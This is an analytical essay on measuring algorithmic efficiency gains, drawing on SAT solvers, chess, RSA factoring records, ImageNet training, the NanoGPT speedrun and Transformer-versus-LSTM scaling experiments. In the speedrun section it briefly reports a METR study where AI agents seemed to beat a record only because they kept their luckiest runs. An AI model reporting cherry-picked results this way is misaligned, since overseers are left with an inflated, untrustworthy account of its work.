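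The same bias can arise within a single domain. Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of "true" and "false" to a set of variables makes a logical formula true. Engineers use it to check chip designs, for example. With n variables there are 2^n assignments, and no known method avoids exponential growth on every formula. A study of worst-case bounds would therefore show only modest progress. Yet modern solvers handle many industrial formulas with enormous numbers of variables. They assign a trial value to a variable, work out its consequences, and record any combination of trial values that leads to a contradiction so that they never try it again. This works well on formulas with much internal structure and poorly on many others.

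Grace found that solvers in SAT competitions had improved by only 5% to 15% a year on average, depending on the type of problem, with very uneven gains on individual problems. Studies of the same period that chose their test problems afterwards found much faster progress. Competition organisers have to pick problems without knowing which ones the next solvers will be good at, whereas someone looking back can pick a problem that was once very hard and is now easy.

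The choice of problems can greatly change the measured saving. Suppose an old solver takes 1,000 seconds on one formula and 10 seconds on another, and a new solver takes 1 second on the first and 10 seconds on the second. The new solver is 1,000 times faster on the first formula and no faster on the second. The total time falls by a factor of about 92, which doesn't describe the change on either formula. Time limits also make the saving harder to measure. If the old solver were stopped after 900 seconds, the experiment would show only that it needed more than 900 seconds on the first formula.

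*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (2020) compared progress in software with progress in hardware. The researchers ran three old solvers, Grasp (1996), zChaff (2001) and siege (2003), on a computer from 2019, and three newer solvers, Glucose (2016), CaDiCal (2019) and MapleSat19 (2019), on a computer from 1999. Each solver had 900 seconds per problem. They concluded that about 20 years of better algorithms had improved SAT solving at least as much as 20 years of better hardware.

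This result puts a lower limit on the compute saved. If a new solver on the old machine takes as long as an old solver on the new machine, the new solver must use fewer operations, by a factor equal to the ratio of the machines' speeds. The 2019 processor's base clock ran 5.6 times as fast as the 1999 processor's, and newer chips also do more work in each clock cycle. If the newer machine were 50 times as fast overall, for example, matching times would imply a 50-fold saving, or a factor of about 1.2 a year over 20 years. The comparison is complicated by memory, because the newer machine had 128 gigabytes and the older one 1.5.

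The researchers wanted problems that were still challenging but not completely out of reach for the old solvers or the old computer. This choice made a comparison possible, but it also excluded problems that only a new solver on a new machine can handle, where the saving may be largest. They acknowledge that no practical comparison of this kind can be complete, because there are so many combinations of solvers, machines and test problems.

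### Chess ratings and opponents

Chess has exact rules, but nobody knows the best move in most positions, so a program's choice of move usually can't be checked against a correct answer. A researcher therefore has to set a threshold for playing strength and a time limit for each move.

The usual threshold is an Elo rating, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated d points above an opponent should score on average

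1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 50 points gives an expected score of 0.57, and a lead of 200 gives 0.76. Only differences matter, so adding 100 points to every rating would change none of the predictions. A rating of 2,800 on one list need not mean the same strength as 2,800 on another, unless enough of the same programs have played on both.

Grace found that chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and that hardware might account for roughly half of this, although the estimates were very noisy. To convert the other half, the gain from software, into compute, we need to know how many points a program gains when its compute doubles. If a doubling is worth 50 points, a software gain of 25 points a year is equivalent to half a doubling, so the compute needed for a given rating falls by a factor of 1.4 a year. If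 a doubling is worth only 25 points, it falls by a factor of 2. If the value of a doubling changes as programs get stronger, the rate of compute reduction can change even while ratings rise steadily.

Using a fixed opponent avoids this conversion. The researcher adjusts one program's compute until it scores 50% against the other. Hippke found that a 2013 version of Stockfish needed about 32 times as much compute to match the 2021 version, which implies that the compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.5 a year. But the result holds only for that pair of programs, and the games are informative only if the two are closer in strength than Stockfish and Rebel 6 were.

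### The factoring records of 2026

Factoring has a clear threshold, because multiplying the two primes proves the answer right. In 1991 RSA Security published a list of numbers to factor, and the largest one factored so far has served as the record since. Grace found that the record grew by about 5.5 digits a year over two decades. Computing power increased about 10,000-fold over the same period, and it was unclear how much of the record's growth came from better methods.

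Recent factoring records all use the number field sieve. After choosing suitable polynomials, the program searches for a huge number of arithmetic relations, a stage called sieving. It then solves a very large system of equations to combine those relations into the factors. For RSA-250, a 250-digit number, *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020) gives about 2,450 core-years for the sieving and 250 for the equations. A core-year is one year of computing on a single core of a 2.1-gigahertz Intel processor. An earlier figure of 4,000 core-years, from *RSA-240 Factored* (Schneier, 2019), is a less useful baseline because it also covers a record in a different problem, the discrete logarithm.

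Eric Lu, of the AI company Cognition, factored the 260-digit number RSA-260 on September 3, 2026. According to *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, on the Czech site Root.cz, the work took about 4,900 days of graphics processor (GPU) time, or about 13 GPU-years. Choosing the polynomials took 643 days, sieving 3,813 and solving the equations 467. RSA-250 took 2,700 core-years, yet by the L[1/3, 1.92] formula, RSA-260 should take about 2.6 times as many steps as RSA-250.

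Most of this difference comes from the machines. A GPU performs thousands of calculations at once, so a GPU-year contains far more operations than a core-year. Lu used the same algorithm and a heavily optimised version of the same free software, CADO-NFS, and moved the most demanding stages to GPUs. AI coding agents helped write the GPU code and tune its settings. Lu estimates that the practical cost of sieving fell about tenfold compared with the best publicly known work, and that the whole computation cost about $414,000. Better settings may have removed some operations, but much of the saving could come from doing the same operations on cheaper, better-used hardware, so the tenfold fall in cost is not evidence of a tenfold fall in compute.

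Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that an Anthropic researcher factored RSA-896, which has 896 binary digits (270 decimal digits), sixteen days after RSA-260 was factored, using the company's AI model Claude and idle GPUs. Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (2026) puts the peak number of high-end GPUs at up to 2,048. Without the running time, this figure is not enough to calculate the number of operations or to tell whether the method had become more efficient.

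The dates of the records are also a poor guide. The record rose by ten digits in the six and a half years after RSA-250, then by another ten in just over two weeks. Neither increase involved a new algorithm. Each came when someone with enough GPUs decided to use them for factoring. New hardware can also make an older algorithm practical again. In July 2026, Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs* project factored the 155-digit RSA-155 with the quadratic sieve, using GPUs with more than a million processing cores in total. The same number was first factored in 1999 with a newer method.

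## Retraining old and new methods to the same threshold

Researchers can compare an old neural network design with a new one by training both on the same data until they reach the same score, then counting the operations each one used. This is like running an old SAT solver and a new one on the same formula. Hernandez and Brown made the first well-known measurement of this kind in 2020, for image recognition. Since 2024, people have also competed in a public contest to train language models to a fixed threshold, measured in seconds instead of operations.

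### The AlexNet measurement

Hernandez and Brown set the threshold at the accuracy of AlexNet, whose success in 2012 started the wave of interest in neural networks. Their own copy of AlexNet reached 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet after 90 passes over the 1.28 million training images. They then trained 14 later designs, mostly with open-source code and its suggested settings, and counted how many passes each needed to reach that accuracy.

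The developers of EfficientNet, a network from 2019, supplied the figures for their own design. AlexNet used 0.77 billion operations per image for 90 passes, while EfficientNet used 0.39 billion for 4 passes. Every pass covers the same number of images, so the saving in training compute is (0.77 × 90) / (0.39 × 4), or about 44. These networks held the record at some point:

| Network | Year | Operations per image (billions) | Passes needed | Saving over AlexNet |
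|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 0.77 | 90 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 2.00 | 8 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 0.57 | 11 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 0.14 | 24 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 0.14 | 20 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 0.39 | 4 | 44 |

GoogLeNet needed more than twice as many operations per image as AlexNet but less than a tenth as many passes through the training data. ShuffleNet saved compute mostly by using fewer operations per image. Some later networks never held the record for least compute. VGG-11's final accuracy was higher than AlexNet's, but it needed about 38% more compute to reach AlexNet's level, so a researcher comparing only those two networks would have found that efficiency had fallen.

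This 44-fold saving was four times the gain that Moore's law would have brought over the same years. But better chips help with anything people run on them, while the saving was measured on one task at one level of accuracy.

Small decisions about training also changed the result considerably. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and the usual schedule cut it tenfold after 30 passes. Many networks then matched AlexNet on exactly the 31st pass. When Hernandez and Brown lowered the learning rate smoothly instead, many of the measured savings grew by a factor of two to four, although the networks' final accuracy hardly changed. AlexNet itself had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 passes, and its last 28 passes added only 0.3 percentage points. If its developers had stopped at 62 passes, the saving would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

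Other choices probably made the figure too low. Developers had tuned the newer networks for the best final accuracy, and only AlexNet had been tuned for AlexNet's level. When Hernandez and Brown shrank ResNet-50, a popular network from 2015, to a size better suited to this threshold, it needed 2.1 times less compute. On the other hand, they counted only the final training run, so the factor of 44 leaves out the compute for the automated search that EfficientNet's developers used to find its design.

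### Translation, Go and Dota 2

Hernandez and Brown also estimated savings at a higher ImageNet accuracy and on three other tasks:

| Task and threshold | Fall in training compute | Period | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, AlexNet's level | 44-fold | 7 years | 16 months |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50's level | 10-fold | 4 years | 17 months |
| English–French translation, Seq2Seq's level | 61-fold | 3 years | 6 months |
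| English–French translation, GNMT's level | 9-fold | 1 year | 4 months |
| Go, AlphaGo Zero's level | 8-fold | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2, OpenAI Five's level | 5-fold | 2 months | 25 days |

The translation and game estimates use published compute figures instead of retraining. They count only the compute the newer system had used when it matched the older one. Seq2Seq, a translation network from 2014, took about 4 × 10^19 operations to train. A full training run of the Transformer took 3.3 × 10^18, and its developers said that it matched Seq2Seq about 20% of the way through, after 6.6 × 10^17 operations, which is 61 times fewer than Seq2Seq took. In Go, AlphaZero used 4.4 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero over its whole run and matched it after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps, so it needed about 8 times less compute to reach the same level (4.4 × 700/390).

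The Dota 2 figure is the weakest because the task was changing. OpenAI trained its first program for ten months while the game's publisher altered the rules about every two weeks, so some of that compute was used to adapt to the changes. The second program trained only on the final version of the game. The period is also so short that the fivefold fall in compute converts to a factor of more than 15,000 a year. Hernandez and Brown warn that the Go and Dota results each come mostly from one research group over a short time, and that the rates are not comparable with those for image recognition. But even if progress in Go then slowed to a further threefold reduction in compute over the next five years, its average rate would still exceed ImageNet's.

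"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" reports similar rates for inference compute. ShuffleNet matched AlexNet's accuracy with 18 times less compute, which implies a halving time of 15 months. At ResNet-50's accuracy, compute fell 10-fold in three and a half years, which implies a halving time of 13 months. Both estimates are based on very few networks.

All of these tasks had attracted a lot of money and research time, and researchers already agreed that progress on them had been great. Grace's evidence on mixed-integer programming had the same selection problem. Hernandez and Brown expected similar rates on other tasks of this kind, but thought the same techniques might save little computation on others, such as certain kinds of reasoning.

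### How the accuracy threshold changes the rate

Hernandez and Brown had worried that the rate would depend heavily on the accuracy they chose, and they were surprised that AlexNet's and ResNet-50's levels gave such similar halving times. Erdil and Besiroglu, who fitted a statistical model to published ImageNet results, found a much stronger dependence. Their thresholds use top-1 accuracy, which counts only a network's first guess:

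| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time (months) | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 7.5 | 3.1 |
| 80% | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| 84% | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000 |

The halving time at the easiest threshold is more than ten times as long as at the hardest. Early methods might need almost unlimited compute to reach 88%, but they need only moderately more than better methods to reach an easy threshold, so the better methods save less compute there. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AlexNet's level was an easy threshold, and that using it made progress look slower than it was.

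But nearly all of the tenfold range comes from the last row. Between 60% and 84%, the halving time falls only from 7.7 to 5.4 months. The choice of threshold also doesn't explain why their overall estimate of about nine months is so much shorter than Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. At 60%, close to AlexNet's accuracy, their own halving time is already under eight months. Most of the disagreement must therefore come from the two estimation methods or the networks they compare.

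Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that one such cause is modern software, which can make an old method look better than it was when someone retrains the network today. Faster software doesn't affect a count of operations, but better starting weights do. Hernandez and Brown believe their copy of AlexNet had better starting weights than the original, though nobody has measured how much this changed the result.

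### The NanoGPT speedrun

Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time. Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), the model must reach a loss of 3.28 or lower on a fixed sample of web text from the FineWeb collection, using eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. A loss of 3.28 is equivalent to choosing among about 27 equally likely tokens. Contestants can change almost anything except the text. Results vary at random from run to run, so contestants must submit enough runs to show that the average loss meets the target. The first record is a 45-minute run from May 2024, in which Andrej Karpathy reproduced the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million weights.

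The record has fallen a long way since then. The most recent times come from Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*.

| Date | Time | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2 |
| October 4, 2024 | 24.9 minutes | Muon, a new method of updating the weights |
| November 19, 2024 | 5.03 minutes | FlexAttention, new software for controlling which earlier tokens the model looks at |
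| January 16, 2025 | 2.99 minutes | Several changes to the network and to Muon |
| March 2026 | 1.43 minutes | Dozens of small improvements since the previous row |
| By late October 2026 | 39.9 seconds | A large table of short token sequences, cheaper early training and faster code |
| October 28, 2026 | 6.7 seconds | Hints from a lookup table built on the machine's ordinary processors |

By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Training time had fallen 31-fold in less than two years, or nearly sevenfold a year. Much of this gain came from existing methods. Contestants had started from a copy of a 2019 model, and most of the first 20 records applied techniques already published elsewhere. An analyst at METR, working with Anthropic's Claude, sorted the records by where the main idea came from. Imported ideas had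 sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas by 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest by 1.6, or about 1.3 a year.

In contrast, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (Gundlach, 2026) spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2 and gets a factor of 1.6 a year. This is the better estimate of how fast the compute needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell, since many of the imported techniques appeared between 2019 and 2024. The estimate holds the training text fixed, so it leaves out gains from better data. A rough allowance for those gains raises it to about 2.2 a year.

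### Seconds and operations

A contestant can win by using fewer operations or by running them faster. Many records came from getting more operations per second out of the same eight GPUs, for example by using numbers with fewer digits or by letting the GPUs exchange results while still calculating. In October 2024, Jordan cut the record from 13.1 to 12.0 minutes by installing a newer version of PyTorch, the software library the contest's code uses.

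The measured time also depends on what the clock excludes. Jordan banned a setting that saved about 3 seconds of training but needed about 25 minutes of preparation, which the clock did not count. After this and another change to the timing rules, the same record's time rose from 2.93 to 3.00 minutes.

During the contest's first nine months, however, time probably fell about as much as operations did. By February 2025, the record had dropped from 45 minutes to 3, a factor of 15, and the training text had shrunk from 10 billion tokens to 0.73 billion, a factor of about 14. If each token took roughly the same number of operations, nearly all of the speed-up came from needing fewer tokens. Gundlach had AI models estimate the operations for every record and reached a similar conclusion for the contest up to early 2026. Running the operations faster had contributed a factor of only about 1.1.

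Another breakdown attributes more of the gain to faster execution. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* estimates how many seconds each change saved during a stretch of 2025. Changes to the model or its training saved about 19 seconds in total, and engineering changes saved about 9. Both accounts can be roughly right, because a third of the gain in a late stretch of the contest is small compared with a 31-fold speed-up.

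The gap between time and operations is much wider if the record starts in 2019. METR cites an estimate by Parker Whitfill that training GPT-2 had become 707 times faster on fixed hardware. Reducing operations by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year would explain a factor of only about 27 to 41 over seven years, and much of the rest would come from faster execution. Karpathy's 2024 code already included many of the execution improvements, so they do not show up in the speedrun. Gundlach estimates that faster execution contributed a factor of only a little over 2 for the largest version of GPT-2, but the prices and training details behind that figure could be wrong by a factor of four. It is not known how much of the early speed-up came from faster execution.

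In a related contest, contestants race to train a model that matches the full-size GPT-2's score on a set of language tests. According to documentation on Mintlify, training took 168 hours in 2019 and 2.76 hours in February 2026. This 61-fold fall in time doesn't measure the fall in compute, because the hardware wasn't the same throughout and chips improved over those seven years.

A separate track of the speedrun avoids the problem by counting training steps instead of seconds. Prime Intellect, an AI company, has published the logs of about 10,000 runs by AI agents competing on this track. The agents were good at adjusting settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to find new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving. In a later round, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compared 18 models, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, reaching the target in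 2,726 steps. Step counts are still an imperfect measure, because a method can need fewer steps but more operations in each one.

### Tuning to one target

When the target stays the same for years, contestants can find savings that work only for that target. Brunborg's 6.7-second run is the most extreme case. Training in this contest runs on GPUs, and the machine's CPUs had been mostly idle. Brunborg used the CPUs to process 37 billion tokens of text and build a table of the tokens that most often follow each short sequence. The model receives these tokens as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

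The hints help most with phrases and passages that appear in the text only a few times. The test sample contains a passage from *Moby-Dick* and one from *The Merchant of Venice*, for example. On several such passages, a model without hints had a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, compared with 0.03 to 0.19 for Brunborg's. Most of the overall gain, however, came from more ordinary text, such as birthday wishes and advertisements.

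This one change cut the time by 83%, slightly more than all the earlier records since the start of 2025 put together. The total speed-up since May 2024 rose from 68-fold to about 400-fold, and the yearly factor doubled from about 6 to 12. The fall in compute is hard to measure because table lookups use hardly any floating-point operations, so a FLOP count would miss much of the work. The method also uses far more text than the 10 billion tokens Karpathy used. The model matches GPT-2's loss partly by looking things up, so it may do worse than GPT-2 on tasks where the table doesn't help.

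The contest's rules limit this kind of tuning. In January 2025 a contestant reached the target in 2.77 minutes, faster than any official record at the time, by dividing the text into tokens differently. This let the model use a vocabulary nearly half as large, which saved operations on every token. Jordan praised the result but left it out of the official records because the rules fix the tokens, so the progress the contest records depends partly on which changes its rules allow.

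Random variation can also look like progress. In a later study, METR (2026) had AI agents try to improve on the record from March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 both seemed to succeed, but the improvement disappeared when METR reran their final code, because the agents had kept only their luckiest runs. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, though smaller than their first results suggested.

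METR also interviewed two frequent contributors, whose answers implied that each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work. The record therefore depends partly on how many people volunteer their time. Few tasks attract such volunteers, and the compute needed for a task nobody is competing on may fall more slowly even if the same savings are available.

### Larger models and other tasks

In October 2024, Jordan tested the speedrun's methods at a larger scale by training a model with 1.5 billion weights, about 12 times as many as in the contest. For $233, it matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage. Doing this with Karpathy's code had cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. The contest record at that time was 3.4 to 3.8 times faster than Karpathy's first run, so the gain appears larger for the smaller model, although the two comparisons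 use different measures. Gundlach also found slightly larger gains in smaller models.

Some of the techniques have spread much further. Two large Chinese language models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, use Muon. Jordan concedes that others are unlikely to work at scale, especially those that restrict what the network can do, such as a cap on how confident its predictions can be. Gundlach suspects that the contest also rewards settings that suit only one size of model. None of the contest's innovations clearly saves more computation as scale increases, and Gundlach and colleagues found that innovations of this kind mattered most in the history of language models. Contestants would have little reason to look for one, since a method that helps only in runs thousands of times larger cannot win.

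In AlgoPerf, a contest run by the industry group MLCommons, contestants submit only a training algorithm, the procedure that updates the weights. The organisers fix the network, the data and the hardware, then time how long each algorithm takes to reach set targets on eight combinations of network and data, for tasks such as image recognition, speech recognition and translation. They also use variations that the contestants haven't seen, which makes it harder to tune an algorithm to a particular target. In the first round, in 2024, the winning entry, based on a method called Distributed Shampoo, trained about 28% faster than the organisers' baseline. In the speedrun, where contestants could also redesign the network and had only one target to meet, the record time fell by more than 90% between May and December of that year.

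## Experiments that isolate single innovations and vary the scale

Contestants in the speedrun add dozens of changes to a model of one size. The record shows the combined effect of the changes, but not what each would save alone or in a larger model. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments on both questions to account for a 2024 estimate that better methods had cut the compute needed to train language models 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, the changes they tested explain very little of that figure. Most of the saving they could account for comes from two changes whose benefit grows with compute.

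### Removing one component at a time

An ablation measures what one component contributes to a working system. The researcher removes the component or swaps it for an older one, retrains the system, and measures how much compute the altered system needs to reach the same threshold. If it needs 1.4 times as much as the original, the component's compute-equivalent gain is 1.4.

Gundlach and colleagues started from a modern Transformer with only 3.6 million weights and tried several learning rates for each variant. They set the threshold at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every variant could reach. This is an easy threshold, because a model with that loss is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 200 equally likely tokens.

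| What changed | Older choice | Newer choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the network rescales its internal values | After each layer | Before each layer | 1.87 |
| Procedure for updating the weights | Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | AdamW | 1.67 |
| How the network represents word order | Sinusoidal encoding | Rotary encoding | 1.44 |
| Function applied inside each layer | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17 |
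| Method of rescaling | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| Schedule for lowering the learning rate | Earlier schedules | Cosine schedule | Under 1.05 |

The inventors of a technique usually reported larger savings than either these experiments or later papers that tested it alongside others. The measured savings also depend on how well the researcher configures the older technique. For example, SGD performed very poorly with batches of more than 128 examples, and its gap to AdamW shrank to 1.67 only with smaller batches and settings from a recent study.

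### Why the separate gains do not multiply

If the components worked independently, their gains would multiply. To check this, Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer in which they replaced four modern components with older ones. The separate gains of the modern components multiply to a 3.55-fold reduction in compute, but the measured reduction was 1.33-fold. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the older type of network it displaced. There, the separate gains multiply to a 21.7-fold reduction, but the measured reduction was 7.9-fold.

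One explanation is that researchers design components to work together. Suppose two components halve the compute needed, but only when a model has both. Removing either one doubles the compute, so multiplying the two results suggests a fourfold saving, even though removing both only doubles it. An old component may also do worse inside a modern network than in the one its inventors built it for.

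How far the gains fall short of the product is less certain, because the estimate depends on the method. The factors of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to runs of many sizes. Comparing individual runs directly gives 2.7 and 5.9 instead, and 2.7 is fairly close to the 3.55 predicted for the four later changes.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, found that the combined gain was almost as large as the product of the separate gains. In a model with about 50 million weights, the separate gains from layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention multiply to 3.65, and the three together gave 3.48. But FlashAttention hardly changes the compute needed, so this is effectively a test of the other two. They also added components to an older design instead of removing them from a newer one. If two components only work together, adding either one alone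 would save nothing, and multiplying their separate gains would understate the combined gain.

### The Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM

An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running memory of what it has read. A Transformer can look directly at every earlier token. To see how the difference changes with scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, tuned the learning rate for each, and fitted a scaling law with a floor of 1.9 to the best results at each level of compute. With rounded constants, the fitted curves are

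Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067).

The Transformer's exponent was larger, so its advantage grew with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4. The retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, almost the same as the modern one's, and a Transformer trained with SGD had a similar slope. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the gains from the smaller changes as constant across scales, and the gain from switching from LSTM to Transformer as dependent on scale.

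Earlier evidence on this point is mixed. A 2021 study of speech models by Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol also found a steeper slope for Transformers than for LSTMs. A 2022 study led by Yamini Bansal compared several designs, including a hybrid of the two, and found little difference in how they improved with more data.

### Dividing compute between model size and text

The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divide compute between model size and training data. Training a Transformer takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model, with N growing as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27, where C is the compute budget. In 2022, DeepMind's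 Chinchilla team found that developers should instead increase both in roughly equal proportion.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of the mistake from the Chinchilla study's formula for loss,

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

With 10^23 operations, Kaplan's rule gives a model with about 220 billion weights and only 75 billion tokens of text. The two fractions in the formula then add up to 0.43, nearly all of it from the shortage of text. The best division of the same budget is about 15 billion weights and 1.1 trillion tokens, which brings the sum down to 0.31. A developer who divides compute in the best way can match the first model with about 7 times fewer operations. The saving varies with scale:

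| Compute used under Kaplan's rule | Saving from the best division |
|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2.6 |
| 10^19 | 1.0 |
| 10^22 | 3.4 |
| 10^23 | 7.3 |
| 10^24 | 18 |

The two rules agree at around 10^19 operations and diverge at larger scales, so an experiment at that scale would not have revealed a problem with Kaplan's rule.

These figures assume that developers followed the rule exactly, but they did not always do so. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on about 300 billion tokens, a smaller model and more text than the rule prescribes for the same compute. By the same formula, a better division of compute between model size and text would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3. If OpenAI had followed the rule exactly, the possible reduction would have been a factor of about 11.

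### Reconstructing the total

Extending these curves to the amounts of training compute used in 2023, roughly 10^22 operations, gives a total gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM, or a factor of about 2.1 a year since 2012. The switch to the Transformer and the better division of compute contribute a factor of about 1,270, which is 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Everything else contributes a factor of about 2.6. The 2024 estimate of 22,000 is about 6.5 times larger than this total. Better data, better ways of dividing text into tokens and many untested small changes could each explain part of the difference.

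The paper's first version gave different figures, which commentators still quote:

| Quantity | First version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over the LSTM at a loss of 5.3 | 6.28 | 7.9 |
| Gain predicted by multiplying separate gains | 16.66 | 21.7 |
| Gain over the LSTM at a loss of 4.4 | 26 | 29 |
| Total gain by 2023 | 6,930 | 3,360 |
| Share of the log gain from the two scale-dependent changes | 89% | 88% |

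The revision slightly raised the gains at small scale but halved the total. Extrapolating this far turns a small change in the fitted curves into a large difference in the total.

### How one series of models can show two rates of progress

In an earlier example, a developer who kept the same method and trained with ten times more compute every year seemed to make steady progress against an older method. The fitted curves show how large this effect could be for the Transformer. An LSTM needs about 24 times more compute to keep up with each tenfold increase, so the gain grows about 2.4-fold a year:

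| Year | Transformer's compute | LSTM compute for the same loss | Gain over the LSTM | Gain over the first year's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 | 5 × 10^22 | 540 | 1 |
| 2 | 10^21 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1,300 | 1 |
| 3 | 10^22 | 3 × 10^25 | 3,200 | 1 |
| 4 | 10^23 | 8 × 10^26 | 7,900 | 1 |

The last column stays at 1 because the developer still uses the first year's Transformer. The compute needed for any fixed threshold hasn't fallen either. Reaching the first year's loss still takes 10^20 operations in the fourth year.

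Real budgets have grown in much the same way. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for leading models has risen 4.2-fold a year. They conclude that part of the steady improvement in methods that earlier studies found may come from this growth rather than a steady supply of new ideas. The four later changes they tested improved the Transformer by a combined factor of only 1.33 between 2017 and 2023, or about 5% a year, while larger budgets kept increasing the value of the original 2017 design.

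### Small models and a long extrapolation

The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million weights, and the largest LSTM had about 20 million. Epoch AI objects that the first version drew conclusions about runs of 10^23 operations from runs of at most 10^18, and under 10^17 for the LSTMs. The difference in slope might change between those scales.

To test how much this matters, Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in each direction. When they kept the LSTM's loss at 10^16 operations fixed at its measured value, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponent without fixing any point on the curve, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The second range is less informative because it includes curves that contradict their measurements. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total in every case, so that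 conclusion is much firmer than any estimate of the total's size.

The LSTM's settings are another weak point, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and few have made the same effort for LSTMs. In one of these experiments, switching off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. According to the fitted curve, getting the same reduction by scaling alone would take about eight times more compute, which is as large as the modern Transformer's whole advantage at a loss of 5.3. If changing other settings would help large LSTMs more than small ones, the measured difference in slope is too large.

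In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 672 models with up to 7 billion weights, using between 2.8 × 10^18 and 8.5 × 10^22 operations each. For the same compute, the xLSTM, a newer relative of the LSTM, consistently reached a lower loss than a standard Transformer. The compute it needs grows in proportion to the length of the text, while part of the Transformer's grows with the square of the length, so the xLSTM can use a larger network. The xLSTM borrows parts of the Transformer's layout, so this result doesn't show how well an LSTM from 2012 could have scaled. But a recurrent network, one that reads text in sequence, need not have the poor slope that Gundlach and colleagues measured. If the xLSTM were the reference method, the Transformer's gain would be below 1.

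Developers also doubt what very small models can reveal. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company tested each change on a series of increasingly large models before training Beam, which uses 23 billion weights for each token. At each size, the company calculated the compute-equivalent gain from the baseline's scaling law, and it accepted only changes that helped reliably across sizes. It found little signal in models using fewer than half a billion weights per token. The largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained is less than a tenth of that size. Using such small models is a bigger problem for measuring changes worth 10% or 20% than for measuring the switch from LSTM to Transformer, which makes a large difference even in tiny models.

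### Gains that shrink with scale

Sanderson and colleagues sorted innovations into "compute-independent" ones, which help at every scale, and "compute-dependent" ones, which help mainly at large scale. They then tested some of each in models of two sizes:

| Change | Gain at about 50 million weights | Gain at about 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
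| Both, with FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

They regard the first three rows as compute-independent, but the combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. Their compute-dependent examples, in the last two rows, both went from harmful to roughly neutral. This fits an advantage that grows with scale but doesn't show that it ever becomes positive. Multi-query attention exists mainly to make inference more efficient, so a training test doesn't measure most of its benefit. The larger model's results are also inconsistent, because both compute-dependent changes ended with a lower loss than the baseline, which by the paper's definition should mean a gain of at least 1.

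*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence that gains can shrink as models grow. It compares AdamW with ten other procedures for updating the weights, all carefully tuned, in models with 100 million to 1.2 billion weights. Inventors of such procedures had typically claimed speed-ups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW. With equal tuning, none exceeded 1.4 times, and the speed-up from the best ones, including the Muon method from the speedrun, fell to about 1.1 times in the largest models. Some of the earlier claims came from comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. Correcting only the learning rate in a widely used recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast.

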